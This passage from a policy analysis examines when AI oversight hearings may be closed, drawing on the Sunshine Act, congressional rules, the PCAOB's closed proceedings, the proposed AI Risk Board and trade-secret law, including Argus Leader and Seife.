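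Swank and colleagues raise a different problem, that committee members may stage their agreement at an open meeting. In their model, members want to seem competent, and competent people tend to reach the same answer, so visible disagreement makes members look less competent. When the public can watch, they settle their differences at an informal meeting beforehand and then show agreement in public. If everyone attends the informal meeting, the public learns nothing new. If only some attend, the decision may draw on less information than it would have in a closed meeting.

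The same model gives a reason to distrust closed meetings. Suppose a committee should change policy only when all its members favor the change. Outsiders who see a change will then infer that the members agreed, and will think better of them. Members who care enough about their reputations may therefore approve a change that one of them doubts, since secrecy lets them hide the doubt.

There is some evidence of informal meetings at the Fed. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that the Board's Monday discussions involved a "much truer give-and-take" than the full committee's meeting the next day. He joined after the change, so he could not say whether the practice had grown because of it. Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they looked only at the regional presidents, who did not attend the Monday discussions. Informal meetings therefore can't account for the whole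 change in how members spoke.

The risk for AI hearings is that legislators and a company could use a closed briefing to agree on what the company will say in public. Legislators have good reasons to hold preparatory briefings, especially on technical subjects. They could limit the damage by disclosing that a briefing took place, who attended and what topics it covered.

### What the Sunshine Act did to discussion within agencies

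Federal agencies have longer experience with open meetings, and it supports the same conclusion. The Administrative Conference concluded in 1984 that the Sunshine Act had made agency decisions less collegial. It found that members had become reluctant to discuss some important matters in public. At some agencies they had switched to one-on-one conversations, memos and messages passed through staff, which weakened the members as a group relative to the staff and the chair. A former insider at the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission similarly said in an account for the Cato Institute that commissioners could visit or call one another about a case before the act, but sent their lawyers instead once it took effect.

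The 1984 finding rests on agencies' own accounts of how they worked, and ACUS acknowledged that there was no accepted way to measure the quality of their decisions. In 2014, ACUS reported that 14 of 32 agencies surveyed said they settled more than 75% of their matters by written vote, without a meeting. Officials still complained that the act discouraged brainstorming, but they said they could generally do their work under it.

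In 1995 a special committee of the conference proposed a better test, a pilot program lasting five to seven years. Members of participating agencies could have met privately if they published a detailed summary within five days. In exchange, they would have stopped using written votes on important matters and held regular open meetings where members could address what they had discussed in private. The conference temporarily closed soon afterward, and its full assembly never considered the proposal. In 2014 the conference said only that it remained interested in revisiting the idea, and that Congress might wish to authorize a trial if some agencies wanted to take part.

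Critics of the Sunshine Act object to making commissioners deliberate in public, but this objection doesn't apply to hearing witnesses in public. A new AI commission could hold open hearings, deliberate privately, and then publish its reasons along with any dissents. Congress would have to write an exception for the private deliberation, which the act does not currently allow as a general rule.

### Protecting a report without closing a hearing

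Companies and their employees may report problems sooner if they can do so confidentially. Aviation is the usual model. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers see near misses that nobody else sees, and they have little reason to report their own mistakes if doing so will lead to punishment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of workers, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025).

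Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. They note that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible, because the two goals call for different designs. A regulator has to reassure people to get frank voluntary reports from them, but it has to be able to penalize someone to enforce accountability. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need a separate system for each purpose.

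This reasoning is persuasive, but the quantitative evidence for it is weaker. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Pilots are seldom at fault in these collisions, so they may have less reason to hide them, and the estimate does not compare reporting with and without a promise of confidentiality. Confidential, non-punitive reporting probably does bring in more reports, but it is uncertain how many more, and the effect could be smaller for a handful of AI companies with large legal departments than for thousands of individual pilots.

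After the July 2026 breach, Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, raised a similar concern about AI. He warned that companies might hide vulnerabilities if they expected a report to trigger punishment or an unwarranted shutdown (Buie-Moltz, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). The fear has some basis in current proposals. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene in certain powerful AI systems.

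Laseter worries about what officials might do with a report, which is not a reason to close a later hearing to the public. OpenAI itself disclosed the breach publicly, though it may have felt it had little choice because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently.

An agency can protect a report without closing the hearing to the public. Protecting a report means limiting who can read it and whether anyone can use it against the person who sent it. The agency might keep an engineer's report and name confidential, use the report as a lead, and then gather its own evidence and question the company in public. US transport investigators hold public hearings on accidents even though aviation also has confidential reporting programs.

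The separation would fail if officials read voluntary reports aloud at hearings, because people would soon stop sending them. Fear of publicity could also weaken mandatory reporting. California's SB 53 requires reports regardless of that fear, but the developer first judges whether an event meets the definition, and a company that expects a hostile hearing may read the definition narrowly. A penalty for failing to report addresses this better than a promise of secrecy. Chris Parker, another Virginia professor, made a similar point to Buie-Moltz about product recalls, which depend on both incentives to disclose defects and credible consequences for companies that fail to act.

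### What rivals and attackers could learn

The remaining argument for closure is that disclosure is irreversible. Officials who wrongly close a hearing can publish the transcript later, but nobody can take back a working attack that a witness describes on a livestream. A careless answer could also reveal to rivals how a developer trains or tests its models. When the possible harm is large, it seems safer to close hearings by default.

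Most of a hearing can usually be held in public without revealing dangerous details, so the risk of revealing them doesn't justify a closed default. Anthropic's public testimony in California, for instance, described its model's hacking results without explaining how to repeat the attacks. Officials can ask for sensitive exhibits in advance, take them in a closed part of the hearing and publish them once the danger has passed. However, a transcript published after a legislature has voted can't help anyone improve the bill.

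### A closed default in practice

The US audit regulator shows what can happen when secrecy is the default. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to oversee the firms that audit public companies. Much of the stock market depends on these audits. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021) cites a count in which the four largest firms audited 99% of S&P 500 companies.

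The board's disciplinary hearings are closed unless the board finds a reason to open them and the accused auditor agrees. Ho explains in *Enforcement Staff Supports Legislation to Make PCAOB Disciplinary Proceedings Public* that the charges also stay secret until the case settles or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, rules on the sanctions. POGO points out that the board is a nonprofit corporation not subject to FOIA, so journalists can't request the files under that law either.

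Critics say that this rewards delay. An auditor who expects to lose can keep its clients by continuing to litigate, while investors know nothing about the charges. The board's own example is Gately & Associates, which issued 29 more audit reports on public companies between the start of the case against it and the disclosure of the charges. The SEC then upheld the board's decision to bar the firm from such work. Ho does not say that any of the 29 reports was wrong. The harm is that investors relied on them without knowing that the board was trying to bar the firm.

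William Ryan, then the board's deputy enforcement director, gave another example in 2022. The board had sanctioned the audit firm Kabani & Company for backdating sign-offs and altering electronic records before an inspection. Ryan thought the firm had fought the case to stay in business while keeping the allegations quiet. That may have been one reason, but the firm evidently had others, because it went on to a federal appeals court after the SEC had ruled against it, when it could no longer keep the allegations secret.

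Ryan also said that public hearings would be good for his own staff, because a case they brought and lost would currently stay out of public view. Closing hearings by default protects officials who bring weak cases, and it prevents a company that wins from citing a public record of the evidence.

In 2012, Barry Melancon, who led the American Institute of CPAs, made a serious argument to Congress against publishing unproven charges. He said that auditors depend on their reputations, and that publishing such a charge could end a career or destroy a firm. A later acquittal might not bring the clients back. The danger is greatest for an individual or a small practice. It is smaller for a frontier developer with billions in revenue, but it would apply to a named engineer whom the company blames for an incident.

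Other regulators accept that risk. The SEC, for example, holds its administrative proceedings in public. It once held non-public disciplinary proceedings for auditors and other professionals but found them unworkable and counterproductive, according to a PCAOB report described in Accounting Today's *PCAOB Pushes for Public Proceedings against Auditors*. In 2010, the PCAOB's acting chair, Daniel Goelzer, said it was time to ask Congress to open the board's proceedings "unless there is some good reason" to close a particular matter (Newquist, *Gird Your Loins, Big 4*, 2010). Senators Jack Reed and Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to do so in 2011 and have reintroduced it repeatedly. The largest accounting firms have opposed the change.

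The latest version is the U.S. Senate's *PCAOB Enforcement Transparency Act of 2025* (2025), which the two senators introduced that September. It was still in committee a year later, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup. The bill would make hearings public unless the board orders otherwise, on its own initiative or after considering a party's request. An accused auditor could still request a private hearing but could no longer insist on one. The bill would also amend the clause on publishing sanctions, most of which now stay secret until any appeal to the SEC is over.

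Of the two proposed amendments, the one on hearings sets no standard for when the board may close them. A board that preferred secrecy could close every hearing by issuing a separate order for each. Legislators who want AI hearings to be open by default would need to list the acceptable grounds for closure and require officials to explain which one applies.

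## The legal grounds for closing a hearing

The Sunshine Act lists ten grounds on which a covered agency can close part of a meeting, and FACA committees use the same list. The House and the Senate each have a shorter list for their committees, and Senator Warner's proposed AI Risk Board would have a broader one. The lists differ most on dangerous but unclassified technical details, business secrets, and officials' discussions of what to do.

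### The ten Sunshine Act exemptions

Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, an agency may close any portion of a meeting that is likely to:

1. reveal properly classified defense or foreign-policy information;
2. deal only with the agency's internal personnel rules and practices;
3. reveal information that another statute protects;
4. reveal trade secrets, or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone else;
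5. accuse a person of a crime or formally censure one;
6. reveal personal information in a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy;
7. reveal law enforcement records, if this would cause one of six listed harms;
8. reveal reports on the examination or condition of banks and other financial institutions;
9. reveal information too early, if this would set off financial speculation, endanger a financial institution or significantly frustrate a planned agency action;
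10. concern a subpoena, a lawsuit, an arbitration or a formal agency case.

The exemption for classified information applies only if an executive order authorizes the secrecy and officials have properly classified the information under that order. A developer can't classify information, so an attack method that its model discovers doesn't qualify just because it is dangerous.

Congress can create further grounds for a particular agency to close a hearing by protecting information in a separate statute other than FOIA. That statute must leave officials no choice about withholding the information, set criteria for withholding it, or identify the types of information to withhold. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the government's nuclear weapons sites, relied on this exemption for a regulation that let it deliberate privately on its health and safety recommendations.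 Two environmental groups sued, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the regulation in a 1992 opinion by Judge Buckley. Congress could give an AI safety board the same privacy by writing similar terms into its founding statute.

The commercial exemption covers only information "obtained from a person." A developer's description of its training methods could qualify, though the developer would still have to prove the methods are secret. A score that a government laboratory gets by testing the model is harder to fit under the exemption, because the government produced it.

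The exemption for accusations covers only accusing someone of a crime or formally censuring them, so it does not apply when a witness describes a company's mistakes or embarrasses it. Anyone directly affected can ask the agency to close a session on this ground, or to protect privacy or law enforcement records. If any member wants a vote on the request, the members must hold one. The act gives companies no equivalent right for trade secrets, although they can still ask.

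For law enforcement records, the agency has to identify one of the listed harms, such as interference with an enforcement case or exposure of a confidential source. It could close the part of a meeting that would identify an engineer who had reported a developer in confidence, but an ongoing investigation alone would not justify closing the whole discussion. The listed harms include danger to the lives of law enforcement personnel, but not danger to the public.

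The litigation exemption lets commissioners discuss privately whether to subpoena a developer or bring a formal case against it. ACUS points out that the exemption does not cover informal adjudication. It probably also does not cover an inquiry that seeks only the causes of an incident. In *Clark-Cowlitz Joint Operating Agency v. FERC* (1986), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency may still need confidentiality after the case is over.

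The most instructive of the remaining exemptions covers bank supervisors' examination reports as a class. AI evaluators have no similar exemption, so a commission that examined AI developers as closely as supervisors examine banks would have to find another ground for each sensitive item.

None of the ten exemptions directly covers an unclassified detail that would help an attacker. Suppose a commission learns that a model has found an unpatched flaw in widely used hospital software. If the software's maker supplied the details in confidence, the commercial exemption may apply. If the commission is about to order a repair, it can argue that early disclosure would frustrate the order, because attackers would use the flaw before it was fixed. If the commission only wants to understand the flaw, it may have no good ground for closing the hearing.

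### Permission to close

The exemptions permit closure but do not require it. Even when one applies, the agency must keep the session open if it finds that the public interest requires openness. For example, a commission could hear a developer's confidential account of a failed safeguard in public if customers were still relying on that safeguard. Other secrecy laws still apply, however, and may forbid officials to reveal classified information or a company's trade secrets.

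If someone challenges a closure in court, the agency must prove that an exemption applied. But *Clark-Cowlitz* also held that courts cannot review an agency's conclusion that the public interest does not require openness, so an agency with a sound exemption faces little legal risk if it gives the public interest no serious thought. The public-interest provision is still useful before the vote, when a commissioner who favors openness, or a journalist writing to the agency, can insist that the agency address it.

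### Why wanting a frank discussion is not a ground

Agencies have tried to protect frank discussion by arguing that it is itself a planned action that publicity would frustrate. The leading case began in July 1980, when the NRC announced a series of public meetings on its budget request. Before the first meeting started, the three commissioners present voted to close all the budget meetings planned for the next 30 days. They turned away a representative of Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government, but admitted two other members of the public.

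The commission closed two more budget meetings in 1981. It argued that publicity would weaken its position with the White House budget office, where its usual tactics included exaggerating its requests and holding back fallback positions.

The D.C. Circuit ordered the commission to release the transcripts of both 1981 meetings. Wright (1982), writing for the court in *Common Cause, et al. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, et al*, explained why the Sunshine Act has no exemption for deliberation. FOIA protects memos that officials write before a decision, on the theory that government cannot work "in a fishbowl." Several agencies objected during drafting that the Sunshine Act gave their meetings no such protection, but Congress deliberately left it out. The Senate committee did not want open meetings to be "reruns staged for the public" after members had settled the matter in private. If the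 exemption for planned actions covered every discussion that publicity might make awkward, agencies would regain the privacy that Congress had refused them.

Wright based a narrower rule on four examples in the congressional reports: an export embargo, a merger awaiting approval, a negotiation with the agency's own employees, and a purchase of land. In each case, early disclosure would lead private parties to act in ways that harmed the government's regulatory or financial interests. Exporters, for instance, would ship their goods before the embargo began. The NRC's budget plans, by contrast, could influence only the President and his budget office. The exemption also stops applying once the agency has told the public what it proposes to do.

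The embargo example would help an AI commission that was about to restrict a model whose weights anyone could download, since people would rush to copy them before the order took effect. It would not let the commission debate in private whether such models are too dangerous to release. According to ACUS, a federal district court similarly held in *Public Citizen v. National Economic Commission* (1989) that an advisory committee could not close a meeting under the exemption to let its members speak candidly.

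Congress may have chosen badly, but it chose deliberately, and an agency can't undo that choice by stretching another exemption.

### The grounds in Congress

The Congressional Research Service lists three general grounds for closing a hearing under House Rule XI: the testimony would endanger national security, compromise "sensitive law enforcement information," or violate a law or a House rule. A separate procedure covers testimony that may "defame, degrade, or incriminate" someone. A committee member or the witness can raise the concern, and the committee then votes on whether to hear the testimony in private. As few as two members may be enough to hold that vote, although the Homeland Security Committee requires a majority to be present.

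A House committee can close a hearing to protect unclassified information, such as an exploit, if its members conclude that disclosure would endanger national security. A commission under the Sunshine Act could not close a meeting for that reason alone.

The House, however, does not list trade secrets as a ground for closing a hearing. A developer that wanted a hearing closed to keep its training methods from competitors would have to show that revealing them would break a law or a House rule, which is difficult when the secret belongs to the witness. The committee can still skip the question or ask it in a private briefing.

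The Senate does protect business secrets, on conditions. The U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, which covers 2019 and 2020, lists six grounds:

- national defense and confidential foreign relations;
- committee staffing and internal management;
- accusations against individuals and invasions of their privacy;
- informers and criminal investigations;
- trade secrets and certain commercial information;
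- anything else that a law or regulation requires officials to keep confidential.

A committee can close a hearing to protect commercial information if an act of Congress requires officials to keep it confidential. It can also do so if the government obtained the information in confidence and secrecy is necessary to prevent "undue injury to the competitive position" of its owner. This second ground doesn't cover information that a company supplied when applying for a specific government benefit, so a developer might have trouble using it to protect the technical description in a federal grant application.

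The Senate's ground for closing a hearing over accusations is much broader than the Sunshine Act's. It covers testimony that would "disgrace or injure the professional standing of an individual," and almost any searching question about why an engineer switched off a safeguard could do that. The ground protects individuals but not companies. Closure is also optional, and members have to vote on it in open session, so a committee that used this ground to spare a chief executive would have to do so publicly.

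Neither chamber's rule directs members to weigh the public interest before they vote. Neither has a ground for frank discussion.

### The proposed AI Risk Board

Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) would give the AI Risk Board its own list of grounds for closing a hearing. In *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (July 2026), the law firm King & Spalding predicted that the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended. If Congress does not enact it before the current term ends in early January 2027, Warner will have to reintroduce it.

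The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it, and would fine violators at least $100,000 a day. It defines a frontier model by dangerous capability, with no fixed compute threshold, so the board's discussions about how strict to make its tests could determine which companies must comply.

Section 3(b)(5)(F) of the U.S. Senate bill would override FACA's ordinary closure rules, set out in the U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022). The board could close a session whenever the Commerce Secretary determined that the matters to be discussed "involve" any of these:

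- classified information;
- sensitive cybersecurity vulnerabilities;
- threat information;
- proprietary business information;
- other information exempt from public disclosure under FOIA.

"Proprietary business information" is probably a wider ground than the usual one for trade secrets. Neither the bill's general definitions nor those for the board's section define the phrase, and the phrase does not include the word "confidential." Companies often label documents proprietary even when competitors already know what is in them. A developer's lawyer could also argue that the phrase must cover something more than trade secrets and confidential commercial information, since FOIA already exempts those. Courts generally try not to treat statutory words as redundant.

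An opposing lawyer would argue that because the last item covers "other" information exempt under FOIA, the first four kinds should be exempt under FOIA too. On that reading, "proprietary" would mean little more than "confidential." Both readings are reasonable. Congress could avoid the dispute by copying the Sunshine Act's wording.

The reference to FOIA matters more, because it appears to bring in the exemption for internal deliberations that the NRC could not obtain in *Common Cause*. That exemption covers memos and letters within or between agencies. A court might find that a live conversation is neither, or that advice from board members who work for AI developers is not internal to the government. But the Secretary would decide first, and would have a plausible reason to close the session whenever the board discussed a staff memo or a draft test.

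The bill also wouldn't require the Secretary or the board to weigh the public's interest in hearing a discussion before closing a session. The board "may" close a session, so it could still choose to keep it open. The omission would make little difference in a lawsuit, since courts won't review an agency's judgment of the public interest anyway. It would matter more before the session, when the Secretary and the board decide whether to close it.

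The word "involve" also sets a low bar. Under the bill, a two-hour discussion of testing standards might "involve" proprietary information because one developer supplied one slide. A Sunshine Act agency, by contrast, can close only the portion of a meeting that is likely to disclose exempt information.

The board would still have to give notice of its meetings and keep minutes, and its members would have to publicly disclose relevant financial and employment ties. But it would apparently not be subject to FACA's requirement that a committee publish an annual summary of its activities after closing meetings.

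There is a good case for giving this board more privacy than most advisory committees have. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) presents the bill as protection against "foreign adversaries and malicious actors," and the board would handle material that could help them. Its members would need top-secret clearances and receive intelligence on cyber threats. They would also discuss unclassified, unpatched flaws, which the Sunshine Act does not clearly protect. The bill would fill that gap by making sensitive vulnerabilities a ground for closing a hearing.

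Privacy might also make developers more willing to share what they know, and separating every mixed discussion into open and closed parts would take time that a small board may not have. Congress has accepted this kind of arrangement before, for the nuclear safety board's private deliberations, and agencies' experience under the Sunshine Act suggests that people can deliberate more frankly in private.

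These arguments support some of the five grounds better than others. They justify protecting information about vulnerabilities and threats, and they give some support to private deliberation, but they do not justify treating evidence and deliberation alike. Under the bill, the Secretary could close a session where a developer presented its test results as easily as one where the board debated them.

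Closing a hearing might not protect a developer's secrets from competitors, because the board would include experts affiliated with AI developers. The bill's conflict-of-interest policy would keep members out of deliberations and votes that would directly and materially benefit their employers, but it does not clearly require them to leave the room while a rival describes its methods.

A narrower clause could serve the same purposes. It could keep the Sunshine Act's ten grounds and its public-interest provision, and add a ground for technical details that would materially help someone carry out an attack. A separate, express exception could allow private deliberation but require a published summary of each discussion.

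### A four-part test

An official deciding whether to close a hearing can ask the requester to name a legal ground, identify a specific harm, show how the evidence is linked to that harm, and show that no narrower measure would suffice. Existing law requires some bodies to apply parts of this test, and the rest is a recommendation.

| Part of the test | Existing law | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
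| Named ground | Sunshine Act agencies, FACA committees and congressional committees need a ground from their own list | Every body that holds hearings on AI should have a list |
| Specific harm | Only some grounds require one, such as frustration of a planned action or, in some Senate cases, competitive injury | Officials should identify who would be hurt, and how, for every ground |
| Link to this evidence | Sunshine Act agencies must show that the session is likely to disclose exempt information | Officials should also explain how the disclosure would cause the harm |
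| No narrower measure | The Sunshine Act and FACA allow closure only of the exempt portion; the First Amendment, where it applies, forbids closing more than necessary | Officials should consider redaction and delayed publication before closing anything |

A request that passes all four parts allows closure but does not require it. Agencies covered by the Sunshine Act must then consider the public interest. Other bodies should do the same, though the House and Senate rules do not require it and the Warner bill would not.

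In the hospital software case, suppose the model's developer asks the commission to close a whole afternoon because its evaluations are sensitive. That request fails because sensitivity is not one of the ten grounds. The developer then narrows its request to the steps for exploiting the flaw. The commission can cite the exemption for planned actions because it has not yet announced that it will order a repair within days. Disclosing the steps would let a competent attacker attack hospitals before they can install the repair.

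The remaining question is whether a narrower measure would work. If the commissioners need to see the steps to decide on the order, they can close the session for that demonstration. If a written summary is enough, the witness can leave out the steps and the session can stay open. The commission should take other evidence in public, including when the developer learned of the flaw and how long it waited to warn the software's maker, because an attacker could not use those dates.

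## Weighing a trade-secret claim

A developer that wants information withheld as a trade secret should have to show that its rivals don't know the information and could profit from it if they did. Details of how a company built a model often meet that test, but facts about what the model did, or what managers knew, usually don't. Federal records law also protects business information that is not a trade secret, and this protection has been broader since 2019, so an official needs to know which rule the developer is relying on.

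### The definition as four questions

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), section 1839 of title 18, allows almost any kind of business or technical information to be a trade secret, including methods, designs and code. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Until 2016 the definition referred to what "the public" knew. Congress replaced "the public" with people who could profit from the information, so a technique that every leading laboratory already uses is not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

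An official can put the definition to a developer as four questions:

1. Is it already known? The developer should check its own model reports, papers and sales material, as well as its rivals'. Reverse engineering is a proper way to learn something, so a fact that any customer can discover by testing the released model is probably not secret.
2. What has the company done to keep it secret? A good answer says which employees have access, which outsiders have received it, and whether they signed confidentiality agreements.
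3. Who would gain from it? The answer should be a competitor, or someone else who could make money from it.
4. How would they gain? The developer should describe what the competitor would do differently, such as skipping a series of failed training runs.

Weak claims tend to fail when the official asks how disclosure would help a competitor. In *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, Varadarajan (2024) describes the legal scholar Camilla Hrdy's argument that information lacks the economic value the law requires if disclosing it would merely embarrass the company.

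A trade secret can be held in an employee's memory as well as in a document, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*. An engineer answering questions from memory at a hearing could therefore disclose one by accident, which is a good reason to agree on the limits of the questioning beforehand.

Congress wrote section 1839 for theft prosecutions and lawsuits between companies. For FOIA requests, courts generally use a narrower definition from a 1983 case. As Varadarajan explains, that definition covers a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make something for sale. A customer list could be a trade secret in a theft case but not under FOIA. The list might still be exempt, because the same FOIA exemption covers confidential commercial information. Most disputes are about that wider class.

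### What "confidential" has meant since 2019

For decades, most courts treated information that a company had to give the government as confidential only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to obtain in future. That test ended with a case in which Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store had taken in food-stamp payments. Retailers guard these figures, which a rival could use to estimate a store's sales and decide where to open its own. A district court found that disclosure might cause some competitive harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered the department to release the figures.

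The department did not appeal, but it alerted the retailers, and their trade association appealed. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), six Supreme Court justices sided with the association. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that FOIA's text does not require competitive harm, and that "confidential" simply meant private or secret when Congress passed the act in 1966. Information is therefore confidential if its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required.

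Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two other justices, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business. He feared that officials would otherwise withhold information for reasons "no better than convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia."

The Supreme Court's 2019 decision changed less for frontier AI than for many industries, because developers give CAISI most of its information voluntarily. Since 1992, the D.C. Circuit had already protected voluntary submissions that the company did not customarily publish, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 After the Supreme Court's Ruling*. The 2019 test would matter more if Congress required developers to report. The Court left open whether information must be submitted under an assurance of confidentiality to be protected, so officials who intend to publish a result should say so before they receive it.

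Since 2019, some courts have examined more closely whether withheld information is "commercial." In the D.C. Circuit's *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023), a watchdog group had asked who supplied the drug for federal executions. The Bureau of Prisons withheld the names, and the district court agreed, partly because the suppliers could lose business if they were publicly identified. The appeals court held that this risk was not enough to make the names commercial, because information must be commercial "in and of itself." But it also reaffirmed that data on a product's good or bad attributes is commercial. Its examples included safety data on medical devices and reports of safety problems at nuclear plants. A developer could cite these examples to argue that its own safety-test results are commercial.

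The watchdog's victory lasted only until March 2024, when the district court decided that the names were commercial after all because they revealed that the companies had sold something to the government. The court also found that releasing the names would cause foreseeable harm (FOIA Advisor's *Court opinion issued Mar. 31, 2024* (2024)).

The Ninth Circuit sided with journalists in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025). They had requested reports on the makeup of federal contractors' workforces, and the department had withheld 16,755 of them. Allied Universal, which supplies security guards, objected that its number of guards showed how much service it could sell. The court held that information is commercial only if it is made for sale or describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. Headcounts alone did not qualify, since sales also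 depended on schedules, wages and other things the reports left out. By the same reasoning, the number of people a developer assigns to safety testing is probably not commercial information.

Even so, the journalists waited years. The department was due to start releasing the reports in February 2026, when much of the data was six to ten years old, according to Seyfarth's *Federal Contractor EEO-1 Reports Set for February Release After FOIA Litigation* (2026). After a similar delay, most AI models would no longer be in commercial use.

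### The foreseeable-harm rule

Congress had already amended FOIA in 2016 to add a separate harm test. An agency may now withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The Supreme Court did not consider this rule because the newspaper's request predated it.

Lower courts then had to decide which interest the business exemption protects. A federal court in California said the exemption protects confidentiality itself. Under that reading the rule would have no effect, because any disclosure ends confidentiality. A court in Washington, D.C., instead required harm to the company's economic or business interests.

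The Second Circuit settled the question for its own region in *Seife v. FDA* (2022). To be withheld under this decision, information must be confidential under the 2019 test, and its disclosure must foreseeably harm the company's commercial or financial interests. The harm need not be substantial. According to Varadarajan, no other federal appeals court had ruled on the point as of early 2024.

*Seife* shows how much a company can still keep secret. Charles Seife, a science journalist, wanted the trial records for a muscular dystrophy drug made by Sarepta Therapeutics. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug over the unanimous objections of its reviewers, who thought the trials deficient. The agency released about 45,000 pages but redacted parts of the study reports. A Sarepta executive testified that rivals could use the missing details to shorten their own research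 or predict the company's next moves. Seife's own expert conceded that the results had a "small incremental value to competitors." The Second Circuit upheld the redactions, adding that FOIA has no exception for disclosures that would serve public health.

Varadarajan sees the foreseeable-harm rule and the stricter reading of "commercial" as promising ways to narrow the exemption. They are an improvement, but the government eventually won both cases she features. Under the harm rule, a developer's claim should fail if it says only that its evaluations are sensitive, but will probably survive if the developer can explain, item by item, what a rival would learn.

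The 2016 rule also applies only to records. The Sunshine Act, which governs meetings, uses the same words as FOIA for business information, so a court would probably apply the 2019 definition of "confidential" to meetings too. But the act has no foreseeable-harm requirement, so a commission might find it easier to close a session about a document than to withhold the document. The commissioners would still have to consider the public interest.

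### What officials risk by disclosing too much

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) gives federal officials personal reasons to be cautious. It makes it a crime for them to disclose business information they learn at work unless a law authorizes the disclosure. An offender loses the job and can get up to a year in prison, while officials who withhold too much don't face prison. The risk of prosecution falls mainly on agency staff, because the Constitution protects members of Congress for what they say in committee.

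The act could also undercut the foreseeable-harm rule. The D.C. Circuit has read the act as covering at least all the information in FOIA's business exemption, so an agency can argue that it need not show harm because another law already prohibits disclosure. The Second Circuit did not decide this point but reasoned that Congress meant the harm rule to have some added effect in business cases. Congress could remove the doubt for AI by expressly authorizing officials to publish certain facts, since the act does not punish disclosures that a law permits.

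Under Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, an agency that may have to release a company's confidential business information under FOIA must generally notify the company and give it time to object. If the agency rejects the objection, it must explain why in writing and notify the company before the release, which gives the company time to sue.

This process leaves officials to weigh only the claims that companies care enough to make. In the workforce case, the Labor Department released the reports of every contractor that did not object. Checking an objection can also narrow it. After a judge ordered Sarepta to review its redactions again, the company and the FDA released some passages they had previously withheld. The executive order does not apply to hearings, but an official planning one could follow the same steps, set a short deadline and ask for answers to the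 four questions.

A company may also claim that disclosure takes its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the pesticide maker Monsanto challenged a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publish safety data and use one company's data to assess another's product. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government must pay if it takes them. The outcome depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so disclosing that data could be a taking. Disclosing safety data submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978 was not a taking, because Monsanto knew that the EPA could publish the data and submitted it anyway to get permission to sell its pesticides.

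Legislators who want AI test results published should say so before developers submit them, because publishing results that CAISI has already received under a promise of secrecy would carry more risk.

Warning companies in advance may not always be enough. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report each brand's ingredients and let the state publish them. The judges did not agree on the reasons, but the lead opinion stressed that the companies got nothing in return except permission to keep selling a legal product. American developers don't generally need a license to release a model, so they could make the same argument. The argument would be stronger for a training recipe, which resembles a list of ingredients, than for a test score.

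### Safety data and the chemical industry

Some safety laws specify in advance that certain facts cannot be secret. The Clean Air Act, for instance, denies trade-secret protection to emissions data. The closest model for AI is section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which protects much of the business information that chemical makers give the EPA but makes an exception for health and safety studies. The exception covers studies of chemicals already on sale and of new chemicals whose makers must notify the EPA before producing them.

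The act defines a health and safety study as any study of a chemical's effects on health or the environment, including the underlying data. The exception does not let the EPA reveal how a company makes the chemical or the proportions of a mixture. For other information, a company that claims secrecy must have a reasonable basis to believe that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, and most claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them. Congress added that harm requirement to the act in 2016, three years before the Supreme Court rejected a similar one under FOIA.

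Dangerous-capability evaluations resemble these studies in the ways that matter most for disclosure. The developer conducts or pays for the test, the result concerns a danger to other people, and those people have no practical way to repeat the test before release. The main difference is that a toxicity study measures what a substance does, while a capability test measures what someone could do with a model. The result also depends on the tools and instructions testers give the model, and finding the best ones takes skill that a rival might want to copy.

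The industry's public answer has been fairly general. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier House draft "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)). This objection concerns giving information to auditors and officials and does not explain why the public should not see results. TechNet, another trade group, said its members support federal transparency rules that build public trust and speed up innovation (Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026)).

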